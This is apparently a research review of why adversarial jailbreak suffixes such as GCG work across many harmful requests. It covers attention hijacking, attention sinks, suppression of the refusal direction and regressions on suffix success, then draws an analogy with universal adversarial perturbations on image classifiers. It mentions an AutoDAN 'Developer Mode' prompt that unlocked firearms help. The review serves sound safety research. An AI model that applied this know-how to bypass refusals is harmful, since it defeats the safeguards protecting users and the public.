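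The researchers assembled the test prompts so that the attacks would start at a 60% success rate, so that figure doesn't show how often the attacks normally succeed. The relative reductions of 85%, 73% and 60% are more informative. Some jailbreaks still worked on each model, either because the damping left part of the hijacking in place or because those suffixes partly work in some other way.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that strengthening the hijacking raised universality. Together with the damping experiment, this makes a good case that hijacking is a cause of universality. It's harder to say how much of the difference between weak and strong suffixes comes from hijacking, because most of it could still have other sources, such as what a suffix adds once the model is attending to it.

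This evidence bears on the two faults that Wei and colleagues found in safety training, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. If a suffix works mostly by reducing the request's influence at the chat-template tokens, it doesn't need to make the model more likely to follow instructions. The fault would then be closer to mismatched generalization, because safety training would have failed to make the model keep using enough information from the request when an odd string follows it. Unfamiliarity alone is a less specific explanation, since random strings are also unfamiliar but hijack much less. If the suffix instead adds a contribution that favours compliance, competing objectives would still be part of the explanation.

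### Attention sinks

Attention sinks may help explain how a nonsense string can draw so much attention. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* describes them as a behaviour in which the first token of a text receives disproportionately high attention, and calls this behaviour crucial for fluent output. The first token is usually a fixed marker that carries no information about the text, so even in ordinary use, a token doesn't need a relevant meaning to attract attention.

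*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses the term more broadly for any token that later tokens attend to disproportionately, including punctuation and chat-template tokens. It finds that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks increased attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. These are relative changes, so a 276% increase would take a success rate from 20% to about 75%, and an 84% reduction would take one from 50% to 8%.

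The paper also reports that a sink token changes later activations along the refusal direction, reducing the refusal signal a little at each layer. These reductions add up, so a suffix can lower the signal substantially even though no single layer accounts for most of the reduction. This suggests that the suffix does more than displace the request, since displacement alone would only stop the signal from building up.

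If sinks are necessary for fluency, developers can't remove the weakness just by suppressing them. They would have to keep the useful sinks and prevent the user's message from creating new ones. The remedy may also differ between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds that models can lack any one of the components that produce the sink in GPT-2 and still have sinks, which indicates that different architectures may produce them in different ways.

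### Larger models and other attacks

Much of the evidence comes from small models. Qwen 1.8B and the three models that Ben-Tov and colleagues used all have between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) report that smaller models remained vulnerable to suffixes while larger ones resisted them, but they had limited computing power, and a longer search might have succeeded. Researchers have no successful attacks to trace in a model that resists every suffix, so it remains unclear whether suffixes fail to hijack larger models' attention or hijack it without preventing refusal.

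In somewhat larger models, attention to the request also falls during an attack. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, ran GCG with 60-token suffixes on 100 AdvBench requests and four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For every head they computed a ratio:

attention rate = attention to the request with the suffix ÷ attention to the request without it

On Gemma 2 9B, the median rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search, before the suffix was optimised, to about 0.3 at the end. Any added text takes some attention, which accounts for the starting rate, but optimising the suffix took away much more. The rate also dropped sharply on the other three models.

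Hu and colleagues then tested two readable attacks: AutoDAN, which rewrites the prompt, and one that fills the prompt with example conversations in which an assistant complies. They replaced varying amounts of the attack text with the placeholder "x". The more of the original text they left, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. This is consistent with a common mechanism, but the comparison lacks a control. Intact text may attract more attention than a row of x's, so we would also need to know how much harmless text of the same length lowers attention to the request.

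The adversarial string's position also matters. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) found that when the string comes before the request, attention at most layers stays on the request and the jailbreak can still succeed. This is consistent with Ben-Tov and colleagues, because a string placed first can alter the activations at the request's own tokens, which a suffix can't do, and so can work without drawing attention away from the request later on. But hijacking the chat-template tokens therefore explains only adversarial suffixes, not adversarial strings in general.

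### Why does the answer stay on topic?

A successful jailbreak produces instructions for what the user requested, so the model must retain the topic even if the suffix crowds out the request just before the answer begins. GCG's target opening restates the request, so the search favours strings that preserve the topic. That doesn't explain how a string can suppress the refusal and leave the topic intact.

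Timing may be part of the explanation. Refusal depends heavily on the information held at the chat-template tokens, which come before the answer. But every token of the answer can also attend to the request itself, which the suffix has not changed. Once the model has begun with "Sure, here is how to", it can still get the topic from the request.

Another possibility is that refusing and choosing a topic place different demands on the same weakened signal. Suppose the model refuses when the refusal signal exceeds 3, and writes about whichever topic has the strongest signal. A suffix cuts everything the request contributes to 30% and adds a little noise to each topic:

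| Signal | Without the suffix | With the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 8 | 2.4 |
| Topic: explosives | 8 | 2.4 + 0.5 = 2.9 |
| Topic: fraud | 0 | 0.5 |
| Topic: gardening | 0 | 0.5 |

The refusal signal is now below its threshold, so the model complies. Explosives is still by far the strongest topic because the gibberish doesn't add another one. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a suffix could weaken the refusal and topic signals equally and still change only whether the model refuses.

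A third explanation is that the suffix affects some attention heads much more than others. Arditi and colleagues looked at only the eight heads that contribute most to refusal, and the suffix may leave information about the topic intact in other heads. Yin, Han and Li (2026) provide the most detailed evidence for this division in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They used several kinds of attack, including GCG, on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, and kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the attacked version. About 10,000 attack attempts produced 378 such cases on Llama-2 and 176 on Llama-3.

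Yin and colleagues then worked backwards from the refusal direction to find the heads that contribute to it, and compared those heads' output on harmless, harmful and attacked prompts. In each model, they found that attacks suppress about 20 heads that respond to harmful requests, most of them in the first four layers. Another group of nearly 20, mostly in the middle layers, became more active under attack.

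Suppressing eight heads of the first kind made Llama-3 answer 95% of the requests it had refused, and Llama-2 82%. Suppressing about 20 random heads made them answer only 4% and 10%. The answers stayed coherent and on topic, so refusal can be switched off in these models without disturbing the topic. The researchers don't claim that real attacks always work this way. Their intervention pushes the heads' output directly against refusal, which a suffix may do less cleanly.

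They also worked out how much each part of the prompt contributes to the heads' output. The request's own tokens had a similar effect on both groups, but the attack text strongly suppressed the first group and activated the second. Some of this contrast is expected, because the researchers grouped the heads by whether an attack lowered or raised their output. The similar effect of the request's tokens is more informative. It suggests that the attacks succeed mainly by adding something that counteracts refusal in particular heads, and less by removing the request.

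Yin and colleagues found that the average activity they measured in the middle layers was 44% lower under attack on Llama-2 and 28% lower on Llama-3 than for plain harmful requests. A simple detector could still recognise most harmful prompts under attack from the activations. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppresses the refusal direction, but they also mention earlier work in which adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results are compatible if the model represents harm and refusal separately.

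A suffix does sometimes make the model lose the request's topic. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that very long suffixes often made a model answer some unrelated request instead of the harmful one. The invented table would lead us to expect this if a suffix became strong enough to introduce its own subject or to reduce the request's topic to the level of the noise. Hu and colleagues raise a similar possibility for a defence that makes attention more concentrated. The model may refuse because its attention settles on the request, or the attack may fail because attention settles on the attack text and the model no longer understands what the user wants. To work, a suffix therefore has to draw enough attention to prevent the refusal while leaving enough of the request for the model to answer it.

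## Does the particular request still matter?

Most suffixes work on some requests and fail on others, even though a suffix acts mainly on the chat-template tokens, which are the same for every request. Single-request suffixes on Gemma 2 2B worked on 11% of requests on average, and even the strongest failed on at least 40%.

The request could matter in two ways. Some requests may be more resistant than others to every suffix, as in the example of a shared refusal threshold. Or a suffix may work better on some requests than on others, so that one string works on explosives and another on fraud. In the earlier formula y(s, r) = m + a(s) + b(r) + c(s, r), the first effect makes b large and the second makes c large. Only a large c would support the request-specific version of the conflict account, in which each refusal depends on its own balance that a suffix must upset.

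### The case for particular pairings

A search that optimises a suffix for a single request does not reward it for working on others. Rajput and Subramanyam (*SALSA*, 2026) warn that suffixes optimised for individual requests can overfit.

Models may also refuse different requests in partly different ways. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) finds internal features in Gemma 2 9B that align with particular categories of refusal. Removing the features for one category selectively reduced refusals in that category. A suffix that suppressed only those features would therefore work only on that category.

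Jailbreaks also increase unsafe responses much more for some kinds of request than for others. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares the same requests with and without attacks. Without attacks, the rate of unsafe responses ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. With attacks, the rate for every category was between 14.78% and 22.66%. The rate therefore rose by at least 13 percentage points for violent crimes, but by at most 2.35 points for sexual content. It isn't obvious that jailbreaks would produce such different increases if they affected every request equally.

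But this benchmark covers many kinds of jailbreak, including some that disguise the request. A model that can't decode the disguise gives no harmful answer, which limits success in every category. Differences between categories of refusal can also be superficial, like the differences in wording that Joad and colleagues saw when they added directions for different kinds of refusal.

### Measuring resistance and push

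To tell whether a request resists suffixes in general or only certain ones, researchers need to try many suffixes on many requests. Ball and colleagues tested the 10,000 suffixes they had generated for each of four models on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark with ten categories of harm. A larger Llama model judged the answers, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

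They then defined r as the refusal direction, a_i as the activation for request i alone, and a_ij as the activation for the same request followed by suffix j. All activations come from the end of the instruction, at the layer where the refusal direction controls behaviour best.

refusal connectivity of request i = a_i · r

suffix push of j on i = a_i · r − a_ij · r

orthogonal shift of j on i = length of [(a_ij − p(a_ij)) − (a_i − p(a_i))]

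The projection p(a) = [(a · r) ÷ (r · r)] r is the part of an activation a that lies along the refusal direction r. Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the request activates refusal without the suffix, and suffix push measures how much of that signal the suffix removes. The orthogonal shift measures every other change at that point.

For example, suppose activations have only two numbers and r is (1, 0). A request has the activation (8, 1), and adding a suffix changes it to (3, 5). The refusal connectivity is 8, the suffix push is 8 − 3 = 5, and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 1 = 4. If the model refuses only when the remaining signal exceeds 4, it will now comply, because that signal is 3.

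### What predicts success

Ball and colleagues used these quantities to predict whether each suffix would unlock each request. They left out every suffix's own request, since they wanted to explain success elsewhere, so each model contributed 100 × 100 × 99 = 990,000 pairs. With p as the probability of success, the regression has the form

log [p ÷ (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ × connectivity + β₂ × push + β₃ × orthogonal shift + interactions + u_i + w_j

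The term u_i allows request i to be easier or harder than its measured features imply, and w_j does the same for suffix j. The interactions are products of two features, and most had small effects. The researchers rescaled each feature, so its coefficient is the effect of raising that feature by one standard deviation.

| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | R², features only | R², with request and suffix identity |
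|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 0.688 | 0.837 |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 0.495 | 0.871 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 0.592 | 0.833 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.194 | 0.661 |

R² is the share of variation that the regression accounts for. All the coefficients are statistically significant except the one for refusal connectivity on Llama 3.2.

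Suffix push has the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity matters more. On Qwen, a typical suffix has about a 3% chance of getting the model to comply with a typical harmful request. If the suffix's push is one standard deviation above average, the chance rises to 39%. If the request's refusal connectivity is also one standard deviation above average, the chance drops to about 20%. The orthogonal shift has a smaller effect, raising the chance on some models and lowering it on others.

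These results fit a shared threshold, where success depends on how much of the refusal signal remains after the push. But refusal connectivity predicted failure on its own only on Vicuna. On the other three models, it had a clearly negative effect, if any, only when the regression also included push. One likely reason is that a suffix can reduce a strong refusal signal by more than a weak one. If a suffix lowers the signals of two requests from 8 and 5 to 2, it works on both, even though one started with a much stronger signal. We would then see no effect if we looked only at the starting signals.

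Two experiments tested whether changing these quantities changes success. In the first, the researchers had Vicuna reword each request ten times. Wordings with higher refusal connectivity were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.18 on Llama 3.2 and −0.08 on Qwen, so connectivity explained at most about 3% of the variation. In the second, they changed the GCG loss on Llama 3.2 to reward suffix push. The best setting raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% of 40,000 pairs, while some other settings lowered it. Push therefore seems to be a cause of success, but rewarding it did not make suffixes widely effective on this model.

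### Do similar requests share suffixes?

Ball and colleagues tested whether a suffix works best on requests similar to the one used to find it, as the request-specific reading predicts. They measured the cosine similarity between that request and the one on which they tried the suffix, using first the model's own activations and then a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences.

The table shows how much the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), rise when similarity increases by one standard deviation. The R² columns refer to similarity in the model's own activations.

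| Model | Odds, own activations | Odds, sentence model | R², similarity only | R², with request and suffix identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | × 1.92 | × 1.25 | 0.048 | 0.627 |
| Vicuna 13B | × 1.06 | × 1.04 | 0.000 | 0.785 |
| Llama 2 7B | × 1.86 | × 1.21 | 0.035 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | × 1.31 | × 1.17 | 0.008 | 0.643 |

All these effects are statistically significant, but with 990,000 observations even a tiny effect would be. Across both measures, similarity alone explains 0.0% to 4.8% of the variation. Also taking into account the specific request and suffix raises this to between 61% and 79%.

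This is evidence against a conflict that depends on the topic. The topic of the original request predicts very little about where a suffix works, compared with the suffix's strength and the request's resistance, which the identity terms capture.

A low R² is compatible with a clear advantage on closely related requests, because few pairs are closely related. With ten requests in each category, a request shares its category with only 9 of the other 99. If similarity only separated those 9 from the rest, Qwen's coefficient for its own activations would mean that the odds of success were nearly ten times as high within a category as across categories. Its coefficient for the sentence model would mean they were about twice as high. These figures are only an illustration, since similarity is a matter of degree. Still, topic may help somewhat on Qwen and Llama 2, even though it can't explain most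 of the successes.

Two requests may also have similar activations because the model is about equally inclined to refuse them, not just because they share a topic. When Ball and colleagues added activation similarity to the regression with the other three features, R² rose by at most 0.016. Its coefficient fell on Qwen but stayed at 0.62 on Llama 2, so on Llama 2 the similarity carries some information that the refusal direction doesn't capture.

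The suffixes that fail on their own request but work on others also count against the request-specific reading. They show that a suffix doesn't have to fit its original request to succeed on others, but fitting it could still help. Testing this would require comparing a suffix's success on its own request with its success on equally resistant requests, and the regressions exclude the own-request pairs.

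If a model is easy to attack, suffixes can often succeed on requests other than the ones used to find them. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein et al., 2026) reports a 51% success rate on such requests for Mistral 7B.

### How much is left for particular pairings?

A suffix could suit a request in ways other than similarity of meaning. For example, it might work on requests with a certain length or grammatical form, whatever their topic. To rule out the possibility that some suffixes suit particular requests, researchers would have to measure the whole of c(s, r), which the regressions don't do.

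The regressions have a term for each request and each suffix but none for each pair, so they don't measure how much particular pairings matter. The unexplained share of the variation, between 0.21 and 0.39 in the similarity regressions, doesn't measure this either. In the usual R² formula for this kind of regression, the unexplained variance is assumed to be π² ÷ 3 for every outcome, so its share depends on how much everything else varies.

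Suffix push doesn't settle the matter either, because Ball and colleagues measured it separately for every pair. In the following invented example, both requests have a refusal connectivity of 6 and the model refuses when more than 3 remains:

| Case | Suffix | Push on explosives | Push on fraud | Requests unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common push | A | 5 | 5 | Both |
| | B | 1 | 1 | Neither |
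| Particular pairings | A | 5 | 1 | Explosives |
| | B | 1 | 5 | Fraud |

Push predicts every outcome in both cases, but only the first case includes a universal suffix. A strong coefficient for push therefore shows how suffixes succeed, but it doesn't show that a given suffix pushes every request equally far.

Other results show that push is partly a property of the suffix. For each model, Ball and colleagues averaged activations over the requests and compared the three most successful suffixes with the three least successful. The successful ones strongly reduced the activations' alignment with refusal, while the others barely changed it. Suffixes with a greater average push also tended to work on more requests. If push depended only on how suffixes and requests were paired, as in the second case above, the two groups would have the same average push.

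Comparing the two tables of regression results suggests that the particular pairing of request and suffix matters too. If the push were just the sum of a request's part and a suffix's part, the identity terms for each request and suffix would already account for it, and adding it would hardly improve the regression. On Qwen, however, R² with the identity terms rises from 0.627 in the similarity regression to 0.837 in the regression with push. It also rises by 0.09 on Vicuna and 0.13 on Llama 2, but by only 0.02 on Llama 3.2. The comparison is rough because the regressions differ in other ways, including the interactions. Still, on Qwen, Vicuna and Llama 2, a suffix seems to push some requests further than others, and those differences help predict which requests it works on.

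### A separate explanation for each jailbreak

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that one general explanation of jailbreak success may be too crude, because different jailbreaks may change different internal concepts and one strategy may not work for every category of harm. They therefore ask why a particular jailbreak succeeded on a particular request.

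Their method, LOCA, starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It looks for the smallest set of internal changes that would bring the refusal back. Each change affects one feature at one token of the jailbreak prompt. If x is the activation at that token, x_o the matching activation from the plain request, and v the feature's direction with length 1, the change is

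x′ = x − (v · x) v + (v · x_o) v

LOCA changes one feature at one token by replacing the feature's value with the one from the refused request, leaving everything else at that token alone. It estimates which change would bring the model's prediction for the first word of its answer closest to the original refusal. It makes that change, recalculates, and repeats up to 20 times.

In early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an average of six to eight changes restored the refusal. In layers where the method worked well, the averages were about nine on Gemma 3 27B, ten on Qwen 3 8B and twelve on Gemma 2 2B. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted for comparison often failed even after 20 changes.

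In one case, Llama answered a request for help with acquiring illegal firearms after an AutoDAN prompt had told it to act in a "Developer Mode". Two changes in a middle layer were enough to restore the refusal. The first strengthened a feature that is active on harmful requests, and the second weakened a feature that is active on harmless requests for computer code. An analysis of an earlier layer needed five changes and was harder to interpret. The last change, which restored the refusal, strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions.

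These explanations bear only indirectly on adversarial suffixes. Kumar and Ahuja took their sample from the dataset in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024), which applies 35 attack methods, including a GCG suffix, to 300 requests. They used only jailbreaks that had succeeded and give no separate results for GCG. GCG accounts for 300 of the dataset's 10,800 prompts, so the averages probably describe mostly other kinds of jailbreak.

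A separate explanation for each case also doesn't imply a separate cause. LOCA would produce a different list of changes for every prompt even if one suffix acted the same way on all of them, because the tokens and their activations differ. A better test would apply the changes that restore refusal for one request to other requests with the same suffix. If they restored refusal there too, the explanation would be general.

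Kumar and Ahuja normally match each token of the jailbreak to a token in a similar position in the plain request. As a check, they matched the tokens of the user's message at random, and LOCA worked about as well. They hypothesize that most of the plain request's tokens carry much the same safety information. LOCA may therefore be restoring a general signal of harm more than details of the request.

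Kumar and Ahuja also judge LOCA's success mainly by the first token, which can mislead because some jailbreaks make the model begin with "I", as a refusal often does, and then answer. In 10% of the successful jailbreaks on Llama and 5.5% of those on Gemma 2, the first word already matched the first word of the refusal. When they checked full answers for 50 Llama prompts, LOCA again prevented more harmful answers than the other two methods.

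Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict from the activation at the prompt's last token whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes were over 80% accurate on three of five models and at least 70% on the other two. But when the researchers left one of the ten most successful attack methods out of training and tested the probes on it, accuracy was often worse than guessing. They conclude that different methods exploit different features.

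This evidence compares attack methods. A probe that works on role-play but fails on Base64 doesn't show whether one suffix acts differently on requests about explosives and fraud. The probes may also have learnt which methods usually succeed. Kirch and colleagues balanced successes and failures across the whole dataset, but some methods succeeded far more often than others, so recognising the method would have helped predict success, though not for a new method. The researchers accept that universal features might exist and that their probes could have missed them.

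### Suffixes drawn without seeing the request

Another test is to choose suffixes without knowing the request. Rajput and Subramanyam trained a generator on existing GCG suffixes and drew new ones from it at random. With 100 tries per request, at least one suffix worked on 96% of 100 AdvBench requests on Llama-2 13B, and on all of them on Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. AmpleGCG-Plus, a generator that is given the request, reached 99%, 100% and 100% on the same models. An attacker who can try often enough therefore doesn't need to tailor the suffix, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for tailoring to show a benefit.

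With a single try, the random suffixes worked on only 5% of the requests on Llama-2. Rajput and Subramanyam infer that success is spread over many weak suffixes instead of a few reliable ones. But suppose one suffix in 20 works on every request and the other 19 work on none. A single try then succeeds 5% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The formula is the same if each suffix works on its own random 5% of the requests. It gives 72% for 25 tries, where Rajput and Subramanyam measured 73%, and over 99% for 100 tries, where they measured 96%. We therefore can't tell from these results whether there are a few universal suffixes or many specialised ones. We would expect the small shortfall at 100 tries if a few requests were especially resistant, but 100 requests are too few to be sure.

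### Common push or separate conflicts?

The data fit better with a suffix pushing on all requests in the same way, and some requests resisting more than others, than with a suffix creating a separate conflict for each topic. The separate-conflict explanation would also have to account for why suffixes differ so much in average strength, and why the meaning of a request predicts so poorly whether a suffix will work on it. Differences in resistance are similar across models. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) finds that requests rank similarly by difficulty on most models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

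The push need not be the same size for every request. If a suffix works by drawing attention away from the request, it may remove a proportion of the refusal signal instead of a fixed amount. Suppose a suffix leaves 40% of the signal and the model refuses when more than 3 remains:

| Request | Signal without the suffix | Push | Signal with the suffix | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 10 | 6 | 4 | Refusal |
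| Fraud | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | Answer |
| Defamation | 5 | 3 | 2 | Answer |

The suffix does the same thing each time and isn't specific to fraud or defamation, but the push differs for every request and is largest for the most resistant one. This could explain why push varies between pairs on Qwen, Vicuna and Llama 2 without assuming separate conflicts. It is a conjecture, since Ball and colleagues don't test whether pushes are proportional to refusal connectivity.

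The account fits Llama 3.2 least well. As on the other models, which request and which suffix are used explains much of the variation, so some suffixes are generally stronger and some requests generally more resistant. But the three measured features account for only 19.4% of the variation, and refusal connectivity has no clear effect. Most of what makes a suffix strong or a request resistant must therefore lie outside these three measurements. One possibility to test is that Llama 3.2 has several partly independent refusal directions, like those Wollschläger and colleagues found in other models.

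## Why can one perturbation fool an image classifier on most images?

Seven years before GCG, researchers found a similar weakness in image classifiers. A single small change to pixel values, called a universal adversarial perturbation, made a network mislabel most of the images they added it to. One explanation is based on the shape of the boundaries between classes, and another on the features the network has learnt.

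An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an image with an alteration that people barely notice but that changes which class the classifier picks. Attackers usually compute the alteration for one image, and it rarely works on others. A universal perturbation is a single alteration that has to work on images the attacker has never seen.

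### One vector for 50,000 images

We can treat an image as a point x in a space with one dimension for every pixel value, or about 150,000 dimensions for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A perturbation is a vector v in the same space. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, call v universal if

size of v ≤ ξ

share of images for which k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ≥ 1 − δ

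Here k(x) is the label the network gives to image x, ξ limits the perturbation's size, and δ is the maximum share of images that may keep their label. The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes, including those that change from a wrong label to the right one.

The procedure starts with a perturbation v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. If an image with v added still has its old label, the procedure computes the smallest extra change that would take it across a decision boundary and adds that change to v. If v then exceeds the size limit, the procedure shrinks it. It repeats passes through the set until v fools the desired share of the images.

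The researchers used 10,000 training images, ten from each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet collection, and tested the result on 50,000 others. They tried one limit that allowed no pixel value to change by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, and another that capped the length of v at 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image.

| Network | Fooling rate, pixel limit | Fooling rate, length limit |
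|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

The rates on the training images were at most 2.4 percentage points higher, so v had hardly overfitted. With only 500 images, fewer than one per class, the procedure still found a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on over 30% of the test images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used a different method and reached a fooling rate above 60% with only 64 images.

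The wrong labels are spread unevenly over the 1,000 classes. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli's team drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster pointed to a single label. The procedure changes labels without targeting any particular one, so these dominant labels must come from the network. The team suggests that they occupy large regions of the image space.

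Dominant labels also help explain why fooling rates can be so high. With two equally common classes and a straight boundary between them, v can fool at most half the images, because pushing every image towards class B leaves the images of B still classified as B. With 1,000 equally common classes, pushing every image into one of them would fool 99.9%.

### Boundaries that face the same way

Near an image, a boundary between classes is roughly flat. A perturbation moves the image across the boundary if its component along the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary, is larger than the image's distance from it.

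Suppose that images have only two pixel values and that three images each lie at distance 1 from their nearest boundary. We add v = (1.5, 0) to all of them:

| Image | Normal, similar boundaries | Component of v | Normal, unrelated boundaries | Component of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.5 | (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.2 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| C | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.2 | (−1, 0) | −1.5 |

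Adding v fools the classifier on all three images when their boundaries are similar, but only on A when the boundaries are unrelated. In the unrelated case, no vector could fool it on all three, because A must move right to cross its boundary and C must move left.

If the decision boundaries near different images were unrelated, a small universal perturbation would be practically impossible in 150,000 dimensions. A random vector of length 2,000 typically has a component of about 2,000 ÷ √150,000 ≈ 5 along the normal to any given boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random vector would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most images, which implies a typical distance to the boundary of about 50. On CaffeNet, random vectors of length 2,000 fooled the network on only 10% of images, compared with 85% for the universal perturbation of the same length.

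To test whether the boundaries were similar, the researchers computed the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each of many images, which points along the normal to the boundary. They found that most of these normals lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space. A random vector of length 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace typically has a component of 2,000 ÷ √100 = 200 along a normal in that subspace. This is well above 50, although half the time the vector points the wrong way. When the researchers drew such a vector from the 100 main dimensions, it fooled the classifier on 38% of new images. The search does better because it picks the best direction in the subspace.

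### Boundaries that curve around the images

Flat decision boundaries do not fully explain why small universal perturbations fool deep networks. In a linear classifier with L classes, the normals to these boundaries span at most L − 1 dimensions, which guarantees a small universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that the normals of deep networks typically span more dimensions than there are classes. Their theorem for flat boundaries guarantees a perturbation whose size grows with the square root of the number of dimensions spanned. For deep networks, this size is much larger than that of the perturbations that actually work.

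They therefore added curvature. Put an image at (0, 0) and its nearest boundary point at (0, 1). If the boundary is a horizontal line, moving sideways never reaches it. If the boundary is a circle of radius R that passes through (0, 1) and encloses the image, moving sideways reaches it after a distance of

√(2R − 1)

which is 3 for R = 5 and 1 for R = 1. The more tightly the boundary curves around the image, the shorter the sideways move, and it works equally well to the left and to the right. If boundaries near most images curve this way along the same few directions, a small vector along one of those directions fools the network on most images, even if the normals have nothing in common.

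Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. They averaged the curvature of the decision boundary near 100 images and kept the most curved directions. Random vectors drawn from these directions fooled nearly 85% of new images, about as many as their original procedure, which needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled clearly fewer. The boundaries were nearly flat along random directions, but perturbations from the original procedure lay along strongly curved ones, even though the procedure doesn't use curvature.

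The researchers conclude that curvature is the governing factor. The experiment supports this for LeNet, but attackers can find universal perturbations without measuring curvature. The 64-image method uses the Jacobian of a hidden layer, which describes how the layer responds to very small changes and contains no information about curvature. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) computes perturbations as a linear function of the network's weights, without any images, and reports high success rates on ImageNet and simpler datasets. These results make it less likely that curvature is the only factor, but they don't refute the curvature account, because such perturbations may still lie along curved directions.

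### Features that people don't see

A geometric account does not explain why the decision boundaries near images of a truck and a bird should resemble each other. The network may have learnt features that people overlook, and a perturbation may contain them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea for perturbations made for single images.

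"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is also robust if that average stays positive when an attacker changes every image in the worst permitted way. Suppose the average is 0.5 and an attacker can lower it by 2. The feature helps classify ordinary images, but under attack the average falls to −1.5, so the feature tends to point to the wrong class. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so the network learns useful but fragile features along with robust ones.

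To test whether perturbations contain such features, the researchers picked a random target class for each training image, perturbed the image until a network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. A picture that people would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% of the time on a simplified version of ImageNet. The perturbations were the only place the new network could have learnt what cats look like.

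Perturbing an image can also slightly strengthen features that people see, which might have helped the new network. In a second version, the wrong label depended on the true class, so all dogs might be labeled "cat". Relying on visible features would then give the wrong answer on the test, but accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%.

Several research groups published comments on these experiments, and according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initially sceptical groups replicated and largely extended the findings. But the features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that contain nothing a new network can learn from. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that usefulness for ordinary classification is too narrow a standard, and proposes judging features by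 whether they are useful across different kinds of learning.

### The image as noise

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, applied the idea of features to universal perturbations. They gave a network an image alone, the perturbation alone and their sum, and recorded the network's scores for all classes each time. They measured how strongly the scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part.

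To check the measure, they took 1,000 random pairs of ordinary images and added the two images in each pair together. In 445 cases the network gave the sum the label of one of the two images, and the correlation correctly identified which one in 96% of those cases.

They then took a universal perturbation designed to make VGG-19 classify images as "sea lion". The network's scores for the perturbed image correlated with its scores for the perturbation alone, but hardly at all with its scores for the original image. The perturbed image looks unchanged to a person, but the original image influenced the scores about as little as random noise added to a photograph does. A universal perturbation designed without a target class also dominated the scores, though less clearly. When a perturbation was made for a single image, the scores for the perturbation alone had little in common with those for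 the perturbed image, and it worked only in combination with that image.

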